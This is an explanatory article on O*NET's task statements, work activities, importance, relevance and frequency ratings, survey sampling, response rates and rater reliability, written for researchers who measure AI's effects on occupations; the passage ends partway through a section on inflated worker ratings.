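# Measuring AI's effects on occupations with O*NET task statements: survey ratings, expert panels and automated scoring

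## What does O*NET record about an occupation?

The Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, is a free public database in which the US Department of Labor describes more than 900 occupations. It records the skills, knowledge and education each occupation requires, describes its working conditions, and lists its tasks in about twenty short statements. The department built it for career guidance and for matching people to jobs. Researchers later began using it to study how AI may change work. Most of them start from the task lists, because it is much easier to judge whether AI can prepare a payroll than whether it can be a bookkeeper. The contents of the lists and the numbers O*NET attaches to each task therefore limit what these studies can find.

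### From dictionary to database

O*NET replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the department first published in 1939 to help employment offices fill vacancies. The last revision, in 1991, described over 12,000 job titles. *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), a National Research Council review of O*NET by an expert panel, reports that trained analysts compiled the dictionary by visiting workplaces, interviewing workers and watching them. This took a great deal of time and money. Critics also complained that the analysts described each job's tasks in terms peculiar to that job, which left no common language for comparing jobs. This complaint applied less to the rest of the dictionary, which rated every job on the same aptitudes, physical demands and training requirements.

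In 1990 the secretary of labor convened an advisory panel, which in 1993 recommended replacing the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) with an electronic database. Contractors finished a prototype in 1996, having changed its working title from "new DOT" to O*NET to distance it from the dictionary. The National Center for O*NET Development has collected the data since 2000, mostly by surveying workers.

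The prototype team worked mostly on descriptions that apply to every occupation, and by the end of the project it had run only one pilot study of occupation-specific descriptions. The task lists, which AI research relies on most, therefore got little attention in the original design. Each task statement still belongs to only one occupation, a property that the dictionary's critics disliked.

### The task statements

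The Center updates the database every quarter, with the main update in the third quarter. Release 31.0, from August 2026, has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements. A task statement is usually one sentence that starts with a verb, such as "Prepare and process payroll information." In O*NET's *Task Statements* file, each statement has its own number, a type (explained below), a date, a source, and a count of the incumbents (people currently working in the occupation) who gave information about it.

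Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so the same duty can appear many times in different words. A researcher who scores all 18,838 statements for AI will score near-duplicates separately, and may give them different scores because they are worded differently.

Some task statements have no ratings yet. Each rated task takes up nine rows in the ratings file, so the file's 165,780 rows cover 18,420 tasks and leave 418 unrated. The same calculation for the May 2026 release leaves 845 unrated, so one update roughly halved the backlog. The data dictionary for that May release (O*NET, 2026) includes examples of unrated statements that analysts wrote for cardiologists in December 2025, such as "Calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements." The columns for task type and number of respondents are blank for these statements. A study that keeps only the tasks O*NET marks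 as central to an occupation would exclude all unrated statements, even those that are central to the work in practice.

A separate file lists 338 "emerging tasks," which are new or revised task statements that analysts propose for future surveys. The analysts draw on comments from surveyed workers, research into new technologies and information from professional associations. For example, one statement for fitness trainers is about adjusting workouts for clients with injuries or sore muscles.

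Tasks are one part of O*NET's content model. In May 2026, the Center reorganised the model under three headings: Worker, Job and Market (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026). Skills, knowledge, abilities, education, interests and work styles describe the worker. Tasks, work activities and work context (the physical and social conditions of the work) describe the job. The task files kept their columns, but the Center renamed some other files and gave the detailed work activities a new style of code. Researchers therefore need the Center's crosswalk to join an older study's activity scores to the current data.

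### The work activities above the tasks

Unlike task statements, work activities describe different occupations in the same terms. They come at three levels of detail, with 41 generalized activities at the top, 332 intermediate activities below them and 2,087 detailed activities at the bottom. O*NET applies the same 41 generalized activities, such as "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers," to every occupation. In O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* file, each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity belongs to exactly one generalized activity. For instance, "Study details of musical compositions" falls under "Study details of artistic productions," which falls under "Getting Information."

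The link between tasks and detailed activities is looser, because each detailed activity covers several tasks, often from different occupations, and one task may have more than one activity. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* has 24,087 such links, an average of about 11.5 tasks per detailed activity and 1.3 activities per task. For example, one task for adult education instructors is "Observe and evaluate students' work to determine progress and make suggestions for improvement." O*NET links it to two detailed activities, "Monitor student performance" and "Evaluate student work." The first belongs to the generalized activity of monitoring processes, materials or surroundings, and the second to that of judging the qualities of objects, services or people, so the task counts towards two branches of the hierarchy.

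The designers of the generalized activities thought of them as the behaviour that underlies tasks. In the National Research Council panel's example, pitching strikes in baseball is a task that draws on the activity of throwing a ball, along with others such as processing information about the batter. The panel found the distinction hard to apply in practice. It asked why "Repairing and maintaining mechanical equipment" should count as a generalized activity when it could equally be a task or a skill, and it suspected that workers have trouble relating the more abstract activities to their own jobs.

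Researchers who study AI sometimes score the activities instead of the tasks, partly because there are fewer to score. There are about nine times as many task statements as detailed activities, and 57 times as many as intermediate ones. Scoring activities also ensures that a duty shared by several occupations gets the same score in each, however the tasks are worded.

Activities achieve that consistency by leaving out some of the context in task statements, and that context may determine whether AI can do the work. For example, monitoring a student's progress in a classroom and monitoring it from uploaded homework would share an activity. O*NET surveys workers on the importance and level of the 41 generalized activities, but its files for the intermediate and detailed activities contain no ratings, only names, codes and links. A researcher who scores activities at these two lower levels therefore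 has to go back to the tasks to learn how much each activity matters in a given occupation.

### Importance, relevance and frequency

O*NET has three ratings for tasks, which people who know the work supply through a survey. O*NET's *Task Ratings* contains these ratings for 911 occupations. The help page *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* on O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, defines them as follows.

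Importance is how much the task matters to the occupation, from 1 ("Not Important") to 5 ("Extremely Important"), and O*NET publishes the mean rating. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job.

Frequency is how often workers do a task, in seven categories: yearly or less, more than yearly, more than monthly, more than weekly, daily, several times daily, and hourly or more. For this scale O*NET publishes the percentage of respondents in each category, so a researcher who wants a single number must calculate it, for example by deciding how many times a year "more than monthly" means. The O*NET website groups the seven categories into three, calling a task frequent if workers do it daily or more often, occasional if they do it more than monthly or more than weekly, and rare if they do it less often.

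Task 23756, one of those listed for shuttle drivers, shows what the raw data look like. In the May 2026 data dictionary, all 66 drivers who answered the relevance question said the task was part of their job, and 62 of them rated its importance, with a mean of 4.84. Of the 61 drivers who rated its frequency, 83% said they did it daily, 7% said hourly or more, and almost all the rest said more than weekly or more than monthly. The file gives a 95% confidence interval for each figure. The interval is narrow for mean importance (4.70 to 4.98) but wide for the share who answered "daily" (50% to 96%). O*NET also flags ratings whose precision falls below its minimum standard.

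O*NET uses the first two ratings, relevance and importance, but not frequency, to classify each rated task as core or supplemental. A core task has a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance of at least 3.0. Every other rated task is supplemental. This includes tasks that most people in the occupation do but consider minor, and tasks that fewer than 67% do, even if their mean importance is the maximum of 5.

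On its website O*NET shows importance on a scale from 0 to 100. The conversion is

S = (O − L) / (H − L) × 100

where O is the original rating, L the lowest possible rating on the scale and H the highest. An importance of 3 becomes (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) × 100 = 50, which is also where the cut-off for core tasks falls. Since the scale starts at 1, a task that every respondent calls "Not Important" gets 0, where a plain division by five would have given it 20. The same formula serves the level scale, which O*NET uses for skills and generalized activities and which runs from 0 to 7, so that a level of 5 becomes 71. To get back from a displayed importance score to the original mean, divide by 25 and add 1.

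### One occupation: bookkeeping clerks

O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* page covers an occupation with about 1.6 million workers in the United States. It lists 28 tasks, 13 core and 15 supplemental. The scores below come from a version of the page that predates release 31.0. O*NET OnLine lists detailed activities for the occupation as a whole rather than for each task, so the last column matches them to the tasks by wording.

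| Task statement | Type | Importance (0 to 100) | Importance (1 to 5) | Closest detailed activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Operate computers programmed with accounting software to record, store, and analyze information" | Core | 94 | 4.76 | "Operate computers or computerized equipment" |
| "Prepare and process payroll information" | Supplemental | 93 | 4.72 | None mentions payroll |
| "Maintain inventory records" | Supplemental | 64 | 3.56 | "Maintain inventory records" |

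Payroll is supplemental despite having the second-highest importance score of all 28 tasks, so under the rule, fewer than 67% of the clerks surveyed must have said it was part of their job. The same is true of the other supplemental tasks here, since even the lowest-scoring one, inventory records, scores 64, well above the cut-off of 50. Eleven of the fifteen supplemental tasks score higher than the least important core task, matching order forms with invoices.

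For bookkeeping clerks, "supplemental" means something close to "specialised." Some clerks run the payroll, while others handle tax forms or prepare trial balances, and these duties may take up much of their job. A study of AI and bookkeeping that kept only core tasks would leave out payroll, bank reconciliation and invoicing, for which software already exists. If the study instead counted all 28 tasks equally, it would describe a clerk who does all of them, which few clerks are likely to do.

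Descriptions of work can lose detail as they move up the hierarchy from tasks to activities. O*NET OnLine lists 28 tasks and 20 detailed activities for bookkeeping clerks. "Maintain inventory records" is worded identically at both levels, but the detailed activity for the first task in the table omits the accounting software and would suit anyone who works at a computer. At the top level, every occupation has a score on all 41 generalized activities, including those that hardly apply. Bookkeeping clerks score 87 for working with computers and 3 for repairing mechanical equipment. These scores make it easy to compare them with mechanics, for example, but the comparison doesn't cover payroll.

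### What the files lack

O*NET release 31.0 does not give the hours that workers spend on each task. The closest measure is frequency, which is a poor substitute because a clerk may answer the telephone every hour for a minute at a time and spend two full days a month closing the accounts. O*NET asks about working time only for the job as a whole, and 68% of bookkeeping clerks report a 40-hour week. How those 40 hours divide among the 28 tasks is unknown, which matters when researchers combine task scores into a score for the occupation.

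Nor does any file rate tasks for AI. The contents list of the O*NET 31.0 data dictionary has no entry for exposure to AI, which is the usual name for the degree to which AI could change how people do a task, and none for automation at the level of tasks. (O*NET has begun to use AI to help produce some of its own ratings, such as those for work styles. There AI is a rater, and the thing it rates is something else.)

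The closest item in the database is a work context survey question about how automated the job is. Among bookkeeping clerks, 21% answered highly automated, 27% moderately, 17% slightly and 35% not at all. This wide spread may reflect real differences between offices as much as different ideas of what "automated" means. The question covers the whole job as it stands today, so the answers cannot show which of the 28 tasks involve automation. They also don't distinguish a language model from a spreadsheet.

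In September 2026 the Center proposed expanding the work context questions from 57 elements to 81. The new elements include remote work, digital collaboration, electronic monitoring and time in front of screens, but the announcement does not list exposure to AI. Work context describes occupations rather than tasks, so even a new question about AI would not give each of the 18,838 task statements its own score.

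## Who rates the tasks, and how?

Most task ratings in O*NET come from people who do the job, and the rest from people with long experience of it. RTI International, a research contractor, surveys both groups for the National Center for O*NET Development. Trained occupational analysts help write the task statements, but they rate abilities and skills rather than tasks.

Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before they survey the public. O*NET's latest approval came on 14 November 2024 and lasts three years, according to its *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* page. To get approval, the Labor Department had to explain each step of the survey and justify the cost.

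### Workers, sampled through their employers

O*NET calls its main survey the establishment method because it samples workplaces first and then workers within them. According to O*NET, RTI starts from a commercial list of about 18 million US workplaces and combines it with federal statistics on which industries employ which occupations. RTI surveys 30 to 50 occupations at a time, grouping those found in the same industries, such as carpenters and plumbers, so one call to a building firm may reach several kinds of worker.

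RTI can leave out some of the industries where an occupation might exist. Federal data suggest that a few bricklayers work for hospitals, for example, but RTI's callers lost credibility when they asked hospitals about them. The Center therefore requires only that the sample cover industries employing at least half of an occupation's workers. To test this rule, it took 18 occupations for which it had covered at least 80% of workers, cut the data back to 50% coverage and recalculated the results, finding no systematic difference. The test didn't cover workers in industries missing from the fuller samples.

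At each workplace, the caller finds a contact person, often a human resources manager, an office manager or the owner. The caller asks about up to ten occupations and stops after finding about five that the workplace has. The contact person then makes a numbered list of the workers in each occupation, and RTI's software picks line numbers at random, up to eight workers per occupation and 20 per workplace. RTI never speaks to these workers. The contact person hands out the questionnaires and reminds people to return them, and RTI calls the contact person 7, 21, 31 and 45 days after sending them.

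Each worker receives $10 in advance and a questionnaire that takes about half an hour, on paper or online. Everyone in an occupation gets the same task list and some background questions. Each worker is also randomly assigned one of three longer questionnaires. One covers knowledge, education and work styles, another covers generalized work activities, and the third covers work context.

RTI needs at least 15 usable copies of each longer questionnaire and aims for 20. Every worker also rates the tasks, so the task list gets at least 45 raters, with a target of 60. The shuttle-driver task described earlier had 66.

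### Occupation experts

Some occupations are too rare, new or scattered for RTI to find workers by calling employers, so it surveys occupation experts instead. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, and must have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor and some experience with the occupation in the past six months. RTI usually draws names at random from the membership lists of professional and trade associations and contacts people directly. Each expert receives $40 and completes the task list and all three longer questionnaires, which takes about an hour and a half.

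Because each expert answers every question, 20 experts are enough to complete an occupation, but then only 20 people rate its tasks instead of 60. By the end of 2022, 15,184 experts had answered for 553 completed occupations, an average of 27 per occupation.

The experts are not a random sample of everyone in the occupation, so RTI publishes unweighted averages of their answers, whereas it weights workers' answers. Who is included could affect the task ratings, because people who join a professional association may do a different mix of tasks from those who don't, and a trainer may have a poor sense of how often other people do routine tasks.

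O*NET (2024) estimates that experts have historically supplied the data for about a quarter of occupations, and expects their share to reach 40% by February 2027. Because employers have become harder to recruit, it planned to use experts for 60% of the occupations it would complete in the three years from March 2024. More task ratings will therefore come from 20 or 30 people per occupation.

### What the analysts rate

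The Center has analysts rate abilities, such as inductive reasoning, because it considers them more abstract than the rest of the survey. A clerk can easily say whether payroll is part of the job but may struggle to say how much inductive reasoning the job requires.

The choice was less clear for skills, which O*NET regarded as only somewhat abstract. In 2006 Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge compared workers' and analysts' skill ratings across a large sample of occupations. They found minimal differences and no clear evidence that either group was more accurate. The Center therefore chose analysts for practical reasons, including cost, and they began rating skills as well in 2008.

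Eight analysts rate each occupation, using information workers supplied about it. O*NET's *Appendix 1. Item Rating Level Statistics* defines the standard error of their ratings as the standard deviation across the analysts divided by the square root of eight. If the eight ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error would be about 0.21.

The standard errors of task and skill ratings measure different things. For a task, the standard error measures how much the rating might have changed if RTI had surveyed other workers, whose jobs may differ. For a skill, it measures how much the eight analysts disagree about one occupation. A smaller standard error for a skill than for a task therefore doesn't mean that O*NET has better information about the skill.

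Analysts also link tasks to detailed work activities, as they did for 205 occupations in release 31.0, and decide which doubtful questionnaires to discard. O*NET now lists machine learning and AI among its data sources, but the new task ratings in release 31.0 came from workers and experts.

### Where the task lists come from

For an occupation's first survey, the survey team compiles a list of tasks from several online sources. The questionnaire gives a definition of the occupation and then the list. Respondents mark whether each task is relevant to their occupation, and rate the importance and frequency of the relevant ones.

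Mean importance is an average among people who do the task, so payroll, a supplemental task, can have one of the highest importance scores for bookkeeping clerks. A researcher who weights tasks by importance alone would treat payroll as central to every clerk's job. Multiplying importance by relevance would correct for this, at least roughly.

Respondents can also write in tasks that the questionnaire's list lacks. When the Center next revises the list, it adds any write-in tasks it considers relevant. In the meantime, analysts may turn the suggestions into emerging tasks. O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* file lists each revised statement with the number of the one it would amend, but it contains no ratings. An emerging task gets ratings only if the Center includes it in a later survey of that occupation.

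Ticking a listed task is much easier than thinking of a missing one, so new kinds of work, such as checking text that a language model has drafted, are likely to be underrepresented until analysts add them. In release 31.0, the Center added or updated emerging tasks for only 49 occupations.

### Falling response

The survey is voluntary, and a worker's answers reach O*NET only if both the employer and the worker agree to take part, which both have become less willing to do. The table gives the response rates that O*NET reports for each stage, and its last column multiplies them to give a rough overall rate.

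| Period | Eligible workplaces that took part | Sampled workers who answered | Both stages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| 2015–2017 | 68% | 57% | 39% |
| 2018–2020 | 55% | 54% | 30% |
| 2020–2022 | 39% | 48% | 19% |

Experts respond more often, though their response rate has also fallen, from 68% in 2014–2016 to 58–59% since 2017, according to O*NET's *Summary of Response Rate Experience to Date* (2023).

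Employers account for most of the decline. O*NET says it asks far more of its contact persons than most workplace surveys do, since they have to list employees, distribute questionnaires and follow up with people who haven't answered. The pandemic made this harder because businesses were short of staff or working remotely. The list of workplaces has also become less accurate. The share of sampled workplaces still operating at the listed address and in a similar industry fell from 83% in 2006 to 75% in 2019, and has since dropped towards 70%.

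For the three years to February 2027, O*NET expected to sample 158,050 workplaces, of which 102,890 would be eligible and 40,128 would take part. Many of the participating workplaces would employ nobody in the occupations RTI was looking for. From the rest, O*NET expected to sample 37,892 workers and receive 18,188 completed questionnaires, about one for every nine workplaces sampled.

Other surveys also have low response rates. By March 2023, the rates for two voluntary federal surveys of employers were 31% (job openings) and 48% (employment costs). Low response rates could still bias O*NET's ratings, even if they are common.

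O*NET reports that nonresponse does not appear to be a significant source of error. It also adjusts the weights so that the workers who answered match the full sample on characteristics such as industry, region and size of workplace. These adjustments can't correct for differences that O*NET doesn't observe. For example, workers with the heaviest workloads may be the least likely to respond, and they may also do a different mix of tasks. The Center gives this concern as one reason it pays people to answer in their own time.

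The Center planned to test larger payments during 2024 and 2025, including $25 for contact persons and up to $20 for workers after they finish. An earlier trial that offered contact persons $20 had no effect on response.

The survey costs the government about $9.7 million a year. That is about $97,000 for each of the 100 occupations the Center planned to complete annually, though it forecast that it would publish only 50 to 100. Respondents spend an estimated 15,150 hours a year on the survey. Employers and their contact persons, rather than the people who rate the tasks, account for about 60% of that time.

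### From questionnaire to database

RTI discards about a tenth of the questionnaires that come back. It drops any in which the respondent rated no task as important or left more than half of a longer questionnaire blank. Analysts also review respondents who said the occupation's description did not fit their job at all and rated fewer than a third of its tasks as important. They check whether someone else filled in the form, such as a nurse or an office manager answering for a surgeon, in occupations where this has happened before. A statistical check flags respondents whose answers are far from everyone else's, and an analyst decides whether to keep their questionnaires.

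This last step may discard valid answers, because a person who answers unusually may have an unusual version of the job. O*NET's account doesn't break down the discarded tenth by reason, so it is unclear how often this happens.

RTI then weights the workers' answers, giving more weight to people the survey was less likely to select. It also adjusts the weights for nonresponse and matches them to federal figures on which industries employ the occupation's workers. It caps extreme weights, but one person may still account for up to 30% of the total weight among respondents to a longer questionnaire.

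The result is a set of rows in the *Task Ratings* file. O*NET prints the importance row for shuttle drivers' task 23756 as an example:

| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scale ID | IM | Importance |
| Data Value | 4.84 | Weighted mean on the scale from 1 to 5 |
| N | 62 | Drivers who rated the task's importance |
| Standard Error | 0.0722 | Uncertainty of the mean |
| Lower and Upper CI Bound | 4.6956 and 4.9844 | The mean minus and plus two standard errors |
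| Recommend Suppress | N | No warning about low precision |
| Date | 08/2025 | Month of the database update |
| Domain Source | Incumbent | Workers supplied the rating |

The O*NET task ratings file has nine rows for each task, one for importance, one for relevance and seven for frequency. Release 31.0 has 18,420 rated tasks, a net increase of 469 from the 17,951 tasks (161,559 rows) in the previous version.

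The frequency rows for this task show how much the weights matter. In one row, the share of drivers who do the task more than once a year but not monthly is 0.24%. If all 61 drivers had equal weight, a single driver would make up 1.6%, so any driver who gave this answer must have had about a seventh of the average weight or less.

Uneven weights and sampling several drivers from one employer both make the results less precise. For the 83% of drivers who said "daily," the file lists a standard error of 11.2 percentage points. A simple random sample of 61 drivers would have had a standard error of 4.8 points. The variance is about 5.5 times as large, so on this question the 61 drivers give about as much precision as 11 drivers chosen at random.

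The suppression flag does not show this. O*NET flags an estimate if fewer than ten people answered, if fewer than 15 answered and all gave the same answer, or if the standard error is more than half the estimate. About 3% to 4% of estimates meet one of these conditions.

An importance rating will seldom break the last rule, because a mean of 3 would need a standard error above 1.5 on a scale only four points wide. The frequency percentages break it easily. In five of this task's seven frequency rows, the standard error is between 68% and 102% of the estimate, yet all five have an "N" in the flag column. O*NET may apply a different rule to frequency, but either way researchers who use these percentages should check the standard errors.

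### How old the ratings are

The Center now publishes new survey results once a year, in the third-quarter release. Between 2005 and 2021 it updated 100 to 126 occupations in nearly every year, and at that pace updating them all takes about nine years. It updated only 78 in August 2025, but the August 2026 release had new task ratings for 205.

These counts imply that the median occupation's task ratings are more than three years old. The August releases of 2024, 2025 and 2026 updated ratings for at most about 365 of the 911 occupations that have them, so at least 60% still have ratings from August 2023 or earlier. Adding the 90 occupations updated in August 2023 brings the updated total to just under half. The median occupation's ratings are probably older still, because this calculation assumes that no occupation was updated twice, and the Center updates some more often than others.

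The answers are older than the dates in the "Date" column, which gives the month of the update rather than the day a worker filled in the form. For most occupations, workers therefore answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or within several months of it, so their frequency ratings describe work that language models had barely affected.

O*NET also publishes a much higher count of updates, an average of 843 occupations a year between 2017 and 2025. That count includes any change from any source, such as new job titles taken from job advertisements, so a recently updated occupation may still have old task ratings. Researchers can check the age of the ratings using the date in the *Task Ratings* file.

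In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor asked the public how to modernise O*NET. In its notice, *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026), the department named timeliness as one thing it wants to improve.

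## How reliable are the ratings that workers and analysts give?

O*NET's ratings are averages of personal judgements. How much researchers can trust them depends on how much the raters differ and whether their answers are right. Interrater reliability is how similarly raters rank the same items, while interrater agreement is how closely their scores match. Validity is whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure.

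Suppose two clerks rate the importance of three tasks. The first gives 2, 3 and 4, and the second gives 3, 4 and 5. Their ratings are perfectly reliable because they put the tasks in the same order with the same gaps, but they never give a task the same score. If both gave every task a 4 or a 5 more or less at random, they would agree closely but have no reliability, because their ratings would not distinguish one task from another. If both exaggerated the importance of all their tasks, their ratings could have high reliability and agreement and still be wrong.

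Ranking tasks or occupations requires reliability, but the exact scores matter when researchers sort tasks into core and supplemental, because that sorting uses fixed cut-offs.

### What averaging can and cannot do

Suppose 20 people rate the importance of a task, and their answers have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the mean is 1/√20, or about 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval is about 3.2 ± 0.44, or 2.76 to 3.64. O*NET would count the task as core, provided enough respondents said it was part of their job, because 3.2 is above the cut-off of 3.0. But the mean rating from another 20 people in the same occupation could easily have been below 3.0.

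Averaging also raises reliability, and the Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single rater, k is the number of raters and R is the reliability of their average. If r is 0.20 and there are 20 raters, R is 4 / 4.8, or 0.83.

The formula works because averaging shrinks the raters' errors but not the real differences between tasks. A single-rater reliability of 0.20 means that real differences account for a fifth of the variance in individual ratings, so there are 4 units of error variance for every unit of real variance. Averaging 20 raters cuts the error variance from 4 units to 0.2. Real differences then account for 1 / 1.2 of the variance, or 0.83 again.

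Both calculations can describe the same data. If the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 1 and single-rater reliability is 0.20, the tasks' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, only slightly more than the margin of ±0.44. Average ratings can therefore rank tasks fairly well, with a reliability of 0.83, and still leave it unclear which side of the cut-off many of them belong on.

The table applies the same assumptions (a standard deviation of 1 and a single-rater reliability of 0.20) to the numbers of people who rate tasks for O*NET. The last row uses the average from a 2010 National Research Council review, which was about 100 raters per occupation.

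| Raters | Who | 95% margin | Interval around a mean of 3.2 | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Minimum for occupation experts | ±0.44 | 2.76 to 3.64 | 0.83 |
| 27 | Average for occupation experts up to 2022 | ±0.38 | 2.82 to 3.58 | 0.87 |
| 60 | Current target for surveyed workers | ±0.25 | 2.95 to 3.45 | 0.94 |
| 100 | Average in 2010 | ±0.20 | 3.00 to 3.40 | 0.96 |

Increasing the number of raters from 20 to 100 raises reliability by only 0.13 but cuts the margin of error by more than half. O*NET's shift towards occupation experts will therefore do little harm to rankings but more to classifications near a cut-off. These margins assume a simple random sample, so the true margins for surveyed workers are wider because of clustering and weighting. The margin is much narrower where workers nearly all agree, as the shuttle drivers did about the importance of their task.

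In a small group, one person's answer can also decide whether a task meets the 67% relevance cut-off. If 14 of 20 experts say a task is part of the job, its relevance is 70% and it can be core, but if 13 do, its relevance is 65% and it is supplemental. Even if 75% of everyone in the occupation does the task, a random group of 20 would contain fewer than 14 such people about one time in five. For a task with 70% relevance, the mean importance rating comes from only the 14 experts who called it relevant, so its margin of error grows to ±0.52.

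O*NET set its precision targets for uses that need less precision than identifying core tasks. The National Research Council reported that virtually all ratings on 5-point scales were supposed to have a 95% interval no wider than ±1, and that about 90% of ratings met the targets. With an interval that wide, a rating of 3.2 could range from 2.2 to 4.2. This may be precise enough for career guidance, but not for deciding whether a task with that rating is core. A study that keeps only core tasks should check whether its results change when borderline tasks are reclassified.

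These calculations all treat the raters' errors as independent. If 60 clerks misread a question in the same way, their average has the same mistake, but its standard error is still small.

### How closely the analysts agree

O*NET's regular reliability reports cover the analysts' ratings of abilities and skills, not the workers' task ratings. They are useful mostly because they show how closely trained raters with the same information can agree.

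In Burgoyne and Reeder's *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities* (2025), eight analysts rated the importance and level of 52 abilities in 78 occupations. The median standard deviation among the eight was 0.35 on both scales, which is the spread when seven analysts give the same score and the eighth differs by one point. The analysts also ordered the 52 abilities within an occupation consistently. The median reliability of the eight-person average was 0.98, against a target of 0.80, and only the ratings for fishing and hunting workers fell below the target.

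They also measured how consistently the analysts ordered occupations on each ability, using 965 sets of ratings from the last ten rounds. The median reliability was 0.93 for importance and 0.95 for level. The results for single abilities vary a great deal, as these importance ratings show:

| Ability | Reliability of one analyst | Reliability of eight analysts | Standard error of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
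| Static strength | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Inductive reasoning | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Information ordering | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Selective attention | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

The second column of numbers follows from the first by the Spearman-Brown formula. Selective attention has a reliability of 0.17 because occupations differ little in how much of it they need. The analysts agree about as closely on it as on static strength, since the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the error in the eight-person average, is the same for both. But the two columns imply that the average scores for static strength are about four times as spread out. Movers need a lot of strength and accountants very little, while nearly every job needs some concentration. A low reliability can therefore mean that the raters are confused or that the things they rate hardly differ, and the coefficient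 alone doesn't show which.

*O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills* (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2023) reported median reliabilities of 0.93 for importance and 0.95 for level across 35 skills. The reliability of a single analyst's importance ratings ranged from 0.42 for time management to 0.86 for repairing.

The first of two reasons to discount these figures somewhat is that the analysts don't always start from scratch. *O\*NET Analyst Occupational Skills Ratings* (Fleisher and Tsacoumis, 2012) describes a change in procedure that lets analysts see the earlier ratings when they rate an occupation again. Eight analysts who start from the same number will agree more closely than if they had rated the occupation without it.

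In the 23rd round of skill ratings, 32 of the 80 occupations were new, so the analysts had no earlier means to look at for them. The median standard deviation for importance rose from 0.35 in the round before to 0.46, then fell back to 0.35 in the round after. With eight raters, 0.35 corresponds to one analyst differing from the rest by a point, and 0.46 to two. Agreement stayed high, but the other 48 occupations were repeats, so the median probably understates the effect of earlier ratings on agreement.

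The second reason is that the analysts all read the same short description. They don't visit workplaces or interview anyone. For the ability ratings, a panel of eight psychologists chose which work activities and features of the work context were relevant to each ability, and O*NET's contractors then removed the ones that workers had rated as unimportant. The National Research Council warned that high agreement might come partly from simplifying the material so much that relevant information is lost. Because the description draws partly on the workers' survey, errors in the workers' answers can also affect the skill and ability ratings.

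### Workers compared with analysts

*A Comparison of Incumbent and Analyst Ratings of O\*NET Skills* (Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge, 2006) found that workers gave higher skill scores on average than analysts and agreed with one another less. Both differences were statistically significant, but the researchers thought them too small to matter in practice. These results led O\*NET to choose between the two groups based on cost.

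*A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies in which incumbents, professional analysts, or supervisors and other senior staff rated jobs. Of these, 214 compared different raters, and the other 85 compared raters with themselves, mostly by having them rate the same job again some weeks later. The paper separates ratings of specific tasks, such as cleaning teeth with a water-pick, from ratings of general activities, such as estimating quantity.

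Raw reliabilities from different studies are hard to compare, because a study with 100 raters will get a higher figure than one with five equally good raters. Dierdorff and Wilson therefore used the Spearman-Brown formula to convert the estimates to common numbers of raters and items. After this correction, task ratings were more reliable than ratings of general activities, both between raters and within the same rater over time. Frequency and importance, two of the three scales O*NET uses for tasks, were the most reliable. Workers rating their own jobs were the least reliable raters.

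These results are encouraging about the task ratings but less so about the people who supply them. However, the meta-analysis was published before O*NET had surveyed most occupations, so it describes job analysis in general rather than O*NET's questionnaire.

Low reliability among incumbents may also reflect real differences in how people do a job, rather than rating error. *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity* (Weekley, Labrador and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies that found this. If so, analysts' ratings may be more reliable because analysts know less about how the work varies.

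Reliability doesn't show which group is more accurate, and there is no definitive description of a job to check either group's ratings against. The experts who advised the National Research Council's panel disagreed sharply. The psychologist Robert Harvey doubted the analysts because they had little first-hand experience of the jobs, but he also counted incumbents "among the least-credible sources of job analysis ratings." The sociologist Michael Handel thought incumbents knew their jobs best and proposed asking them plainer questions. The panel did not choose between them, but it pointed out an inconsistency in how O*NET assigns ratings to the two groups. If analysts rate skills and abilities because those are abstract, it is odd that workers rated their occupation's need for equally abstract traits such as dependability and integrity.

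Weekley and colleagues tested the accuracy of ratings directly, at least for personality traits. They asked 1,533 employees in 25 organisations to rate how important each trait was to a job. They compared these ratings with 48 studies, covering 12,210 employees, of how well the same traits predicted performance in that kind of job. If the raters understood the job, the traits they rated as more important should have predicted performance better. In three of four samples they tended to, with correlations of around 0.5.

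Supervisors and people who said they knew the job extremely well gave the most accurate ratings. Years in the job or the industry made no difference to accuracy. These findings give some support to O*NET's practice of accepting supervisors and trainers as occupation experts, and less support to its requirement of five years' experience.

Supervisors seem to lose their advantage when they rate tasks. Weekley and colleagues cite one study in which incumbents rated the frequency of tasks more accurately than observers did, and two in which incumbents and supervisors rated lists of tasks similarly. That makes sense, because workers know how often they do something, while supervisors see only part of it. Supervisors are better placed to answer questions that require comparing workers, such as which traits make some people better at the job.

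### Inflated and careless answers

Workers may also have reasons to exaggerate the demands of their jobs. O*NET's contractors say respondents may hope to influence pay or training, and give this as one reason for having analysts rate skills and abilities.

Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004), in *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*, ran a field experiment to test whether workers inflate their ratings of statements about the tasks, abilities and competencies in their jobs. The workers inflated the ability statements more than the task statements on every rating scale, mainly by claiming abilities that weren't essential to the job. As a result, more workers endorsed the ability statements, but the average rating of those statements went down.

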